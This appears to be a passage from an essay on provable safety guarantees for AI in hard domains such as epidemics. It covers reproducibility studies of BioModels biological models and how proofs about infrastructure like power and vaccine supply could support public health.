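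An epidemic responds much more slowly. Suppose a new policy takes two weeks to affect hospital admissions, and until then admissions double every three to six days, depending on how people behave. After two weeks they could be 5 to 25 times today's level. To prove that the hospitals won't overflow, a health agency would need room for the 25-fold increase, even if it expects a much smaller one. No policy it adopts today can change admissions during those two weeks, so if there aren't enough beds, the verifier will reject every option, including doing nothing.

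The sample specification in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis partly addresses the problem of unavoidable harm. It limits the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, so an AI that advises on an epidemic could pass even though some harm is unavoidable. But the verifier must compare what happens if the AI acts with what happens if it does nothing. Both outcomes depend on how people behave, so a wide set of possible behaviours can still prevent a proof.

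Modellers could also attach probabilities to behaviour. If a million households each use between 0 and 2 kilowatts, their total use could be anywhere from zero to 2 gigawatts. If the households act independently, the total will almost certainly be very close to its average, so a probabilistic guarantee could use a much narrower range. But households don't act independently when a football match ends and many people put the kettle on at once, or when news of an outbreak keeps people across a city at home.

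Sets model deliberate attackers better than probabilities do, because attackers look for the worst case. A screening program that is safe against every order in a set is safe against a clever customer who chooses from that set. The remaining risk is that the customer thinks of an order the modeller left out.

### Biological models that nobody could rerun

Biologists have shared mathematical models for decades, so their experience shows some of the problems a library in a harder domain would face. In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling* (2021), Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues, who work with the public database BioModels, tried to reproduce 455 published biological models from 152 journals. The models consisted of ordinary differential equations and should have been among the easiest to rerun. The researchers rebuilt each model from its paper and counted it as reproduced if different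 software could match at least one of the main simulation figures.

| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced directly from the paper | 233 | 51% |
| Reproduced after the researchers corrected errors | 40 | 9% |
| Reproduced with the original authors' help | 13 | 3% |
| Never reproduced | 169 | 37% |

Tiwari and colleagues identified a cause for 99 of the 169 failures and could not explain the other 70. Among the 99, the papers left out parameter values in 52 cases and starting values in 44, and the equations were inconsistent in 36 (some models had more than one fault). The errors they corrected included wrong signs, missing terms, misplaced decimal points and wrong units. They contacted authors about 90 models, and only 27 replied.

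The sample wasn't random, since the database's priorities and incoming submissions determined which models the researchers checked. They think the true failure rate is higher, because they were less likely to select models that looked hopeless at first sight. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice*, a paper about modelling how drugs move through the body, reports a much higher failure rate of over 95% across more than 1,200 models. That figure deserves little weight, because it comes from a personal communication quoted in another paper.

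Most of the identified faults have nothing to do with the difficulty of biology, and a formal library would prevent some of them. Lean would reject a calculation with a missing parameter, and a wrong sign would often break a proof that some total stays constant. But Lean would accept 0.01 in place of 0.001 unless a theorem limited that value.

Even among the 66 models that authors had submitted in the field's common format, which about 280 programs support, 29 failed the direct test. Checking took about a week per model, so the whole study amounts to roughly nine years of work for one person. Anyone running a library of biological models would have to pay for similar checks, though AI could now do much of the routine work.

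A later repair effort had better results. *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* (Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,055 differential-equation models that the database's staff had already checked. About half of the database's checked models came with files describing how to run the simulation, and almost all of those files had at least one mistake, usually minor. After repairs to the files, models and simulators, 932 models (88%) gave the same results in at least two simulators. But for more than half of the models, the researchers had no record of the original experiment and ran a short generic simulation instead. Smith and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators does not show that a model fits the biology.

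Missing values and neglected files are common in models of both infrastructure and biology, and NERC found wrong settings in many planners' models of solar plants. Good habits of documentation and testing should therefore transfer between the two domains. Biologists have the further problem that even a perfectly documented model may rest on a mistaken theory of the disease.

### Harder domains that act through infrastructure

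A public health agency may get more from the infrastructure models than from any mathematics they share with epidemiology. Patients in an epidemic need electricity, oxygen, food and medicine, which all arrive through systems that engineers understand fairly well. Ammann's list of possible applications includes vaccine and drug supply chains, which are part of both infrastructure and public health.

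Suppose a clinic's refrigerator keeps vaccines cold for five hours without power. If the grid operator can prove that no outage at the clinic will last longer than four hours, the agency can prove that outages won't spoil any doses, as long as the refrigerator gets cold again between outages. The agency doesn't need a theory of the virus for this, but it does need to check that the operator's proof allows for how people use electricity during an epidemic. If a lockdown shifted demand outside the range in the proof, the guarantee for the vaccines would no longer hold.

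An infrastructure model can also replace a question about biology with one about capacity. It may be impossible to predict how many patients will need oxygen next month, but an engineer might prove that a region can supply 2,000. The agency would then know at what point to ask for help, even though 3,000 patients might need oxygen.

The two kinds of model are harder to separate when the systems they describe affect each other. Suppose every 1% rise in illness keeps enough drivers at home to cut vaccine deliveries by 0.5%, and every 1% fall in deliveries raises illness by 0.8%. The product of these two gains is 0.4, which is below 1, so by the small-gain theorem an initial 6% rise in illness can grow to at most 10%. A logistics company could estimate the first gain from its own records, with help from a supply-chain library. Only an epidemiologist could estimate the second, and if it were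 above 2, the product would exceed 1 and the theorem would give no limit.

Even so, this approach is probably the most dependable way for infrastructure models to help with harder domains, because it uses them for the systems they describe. But it covers only harm that passes through those systems. A bank run or an engineered virus, for example, could do most of its damage while every grid, warehouse and refrigerator worked as specified.
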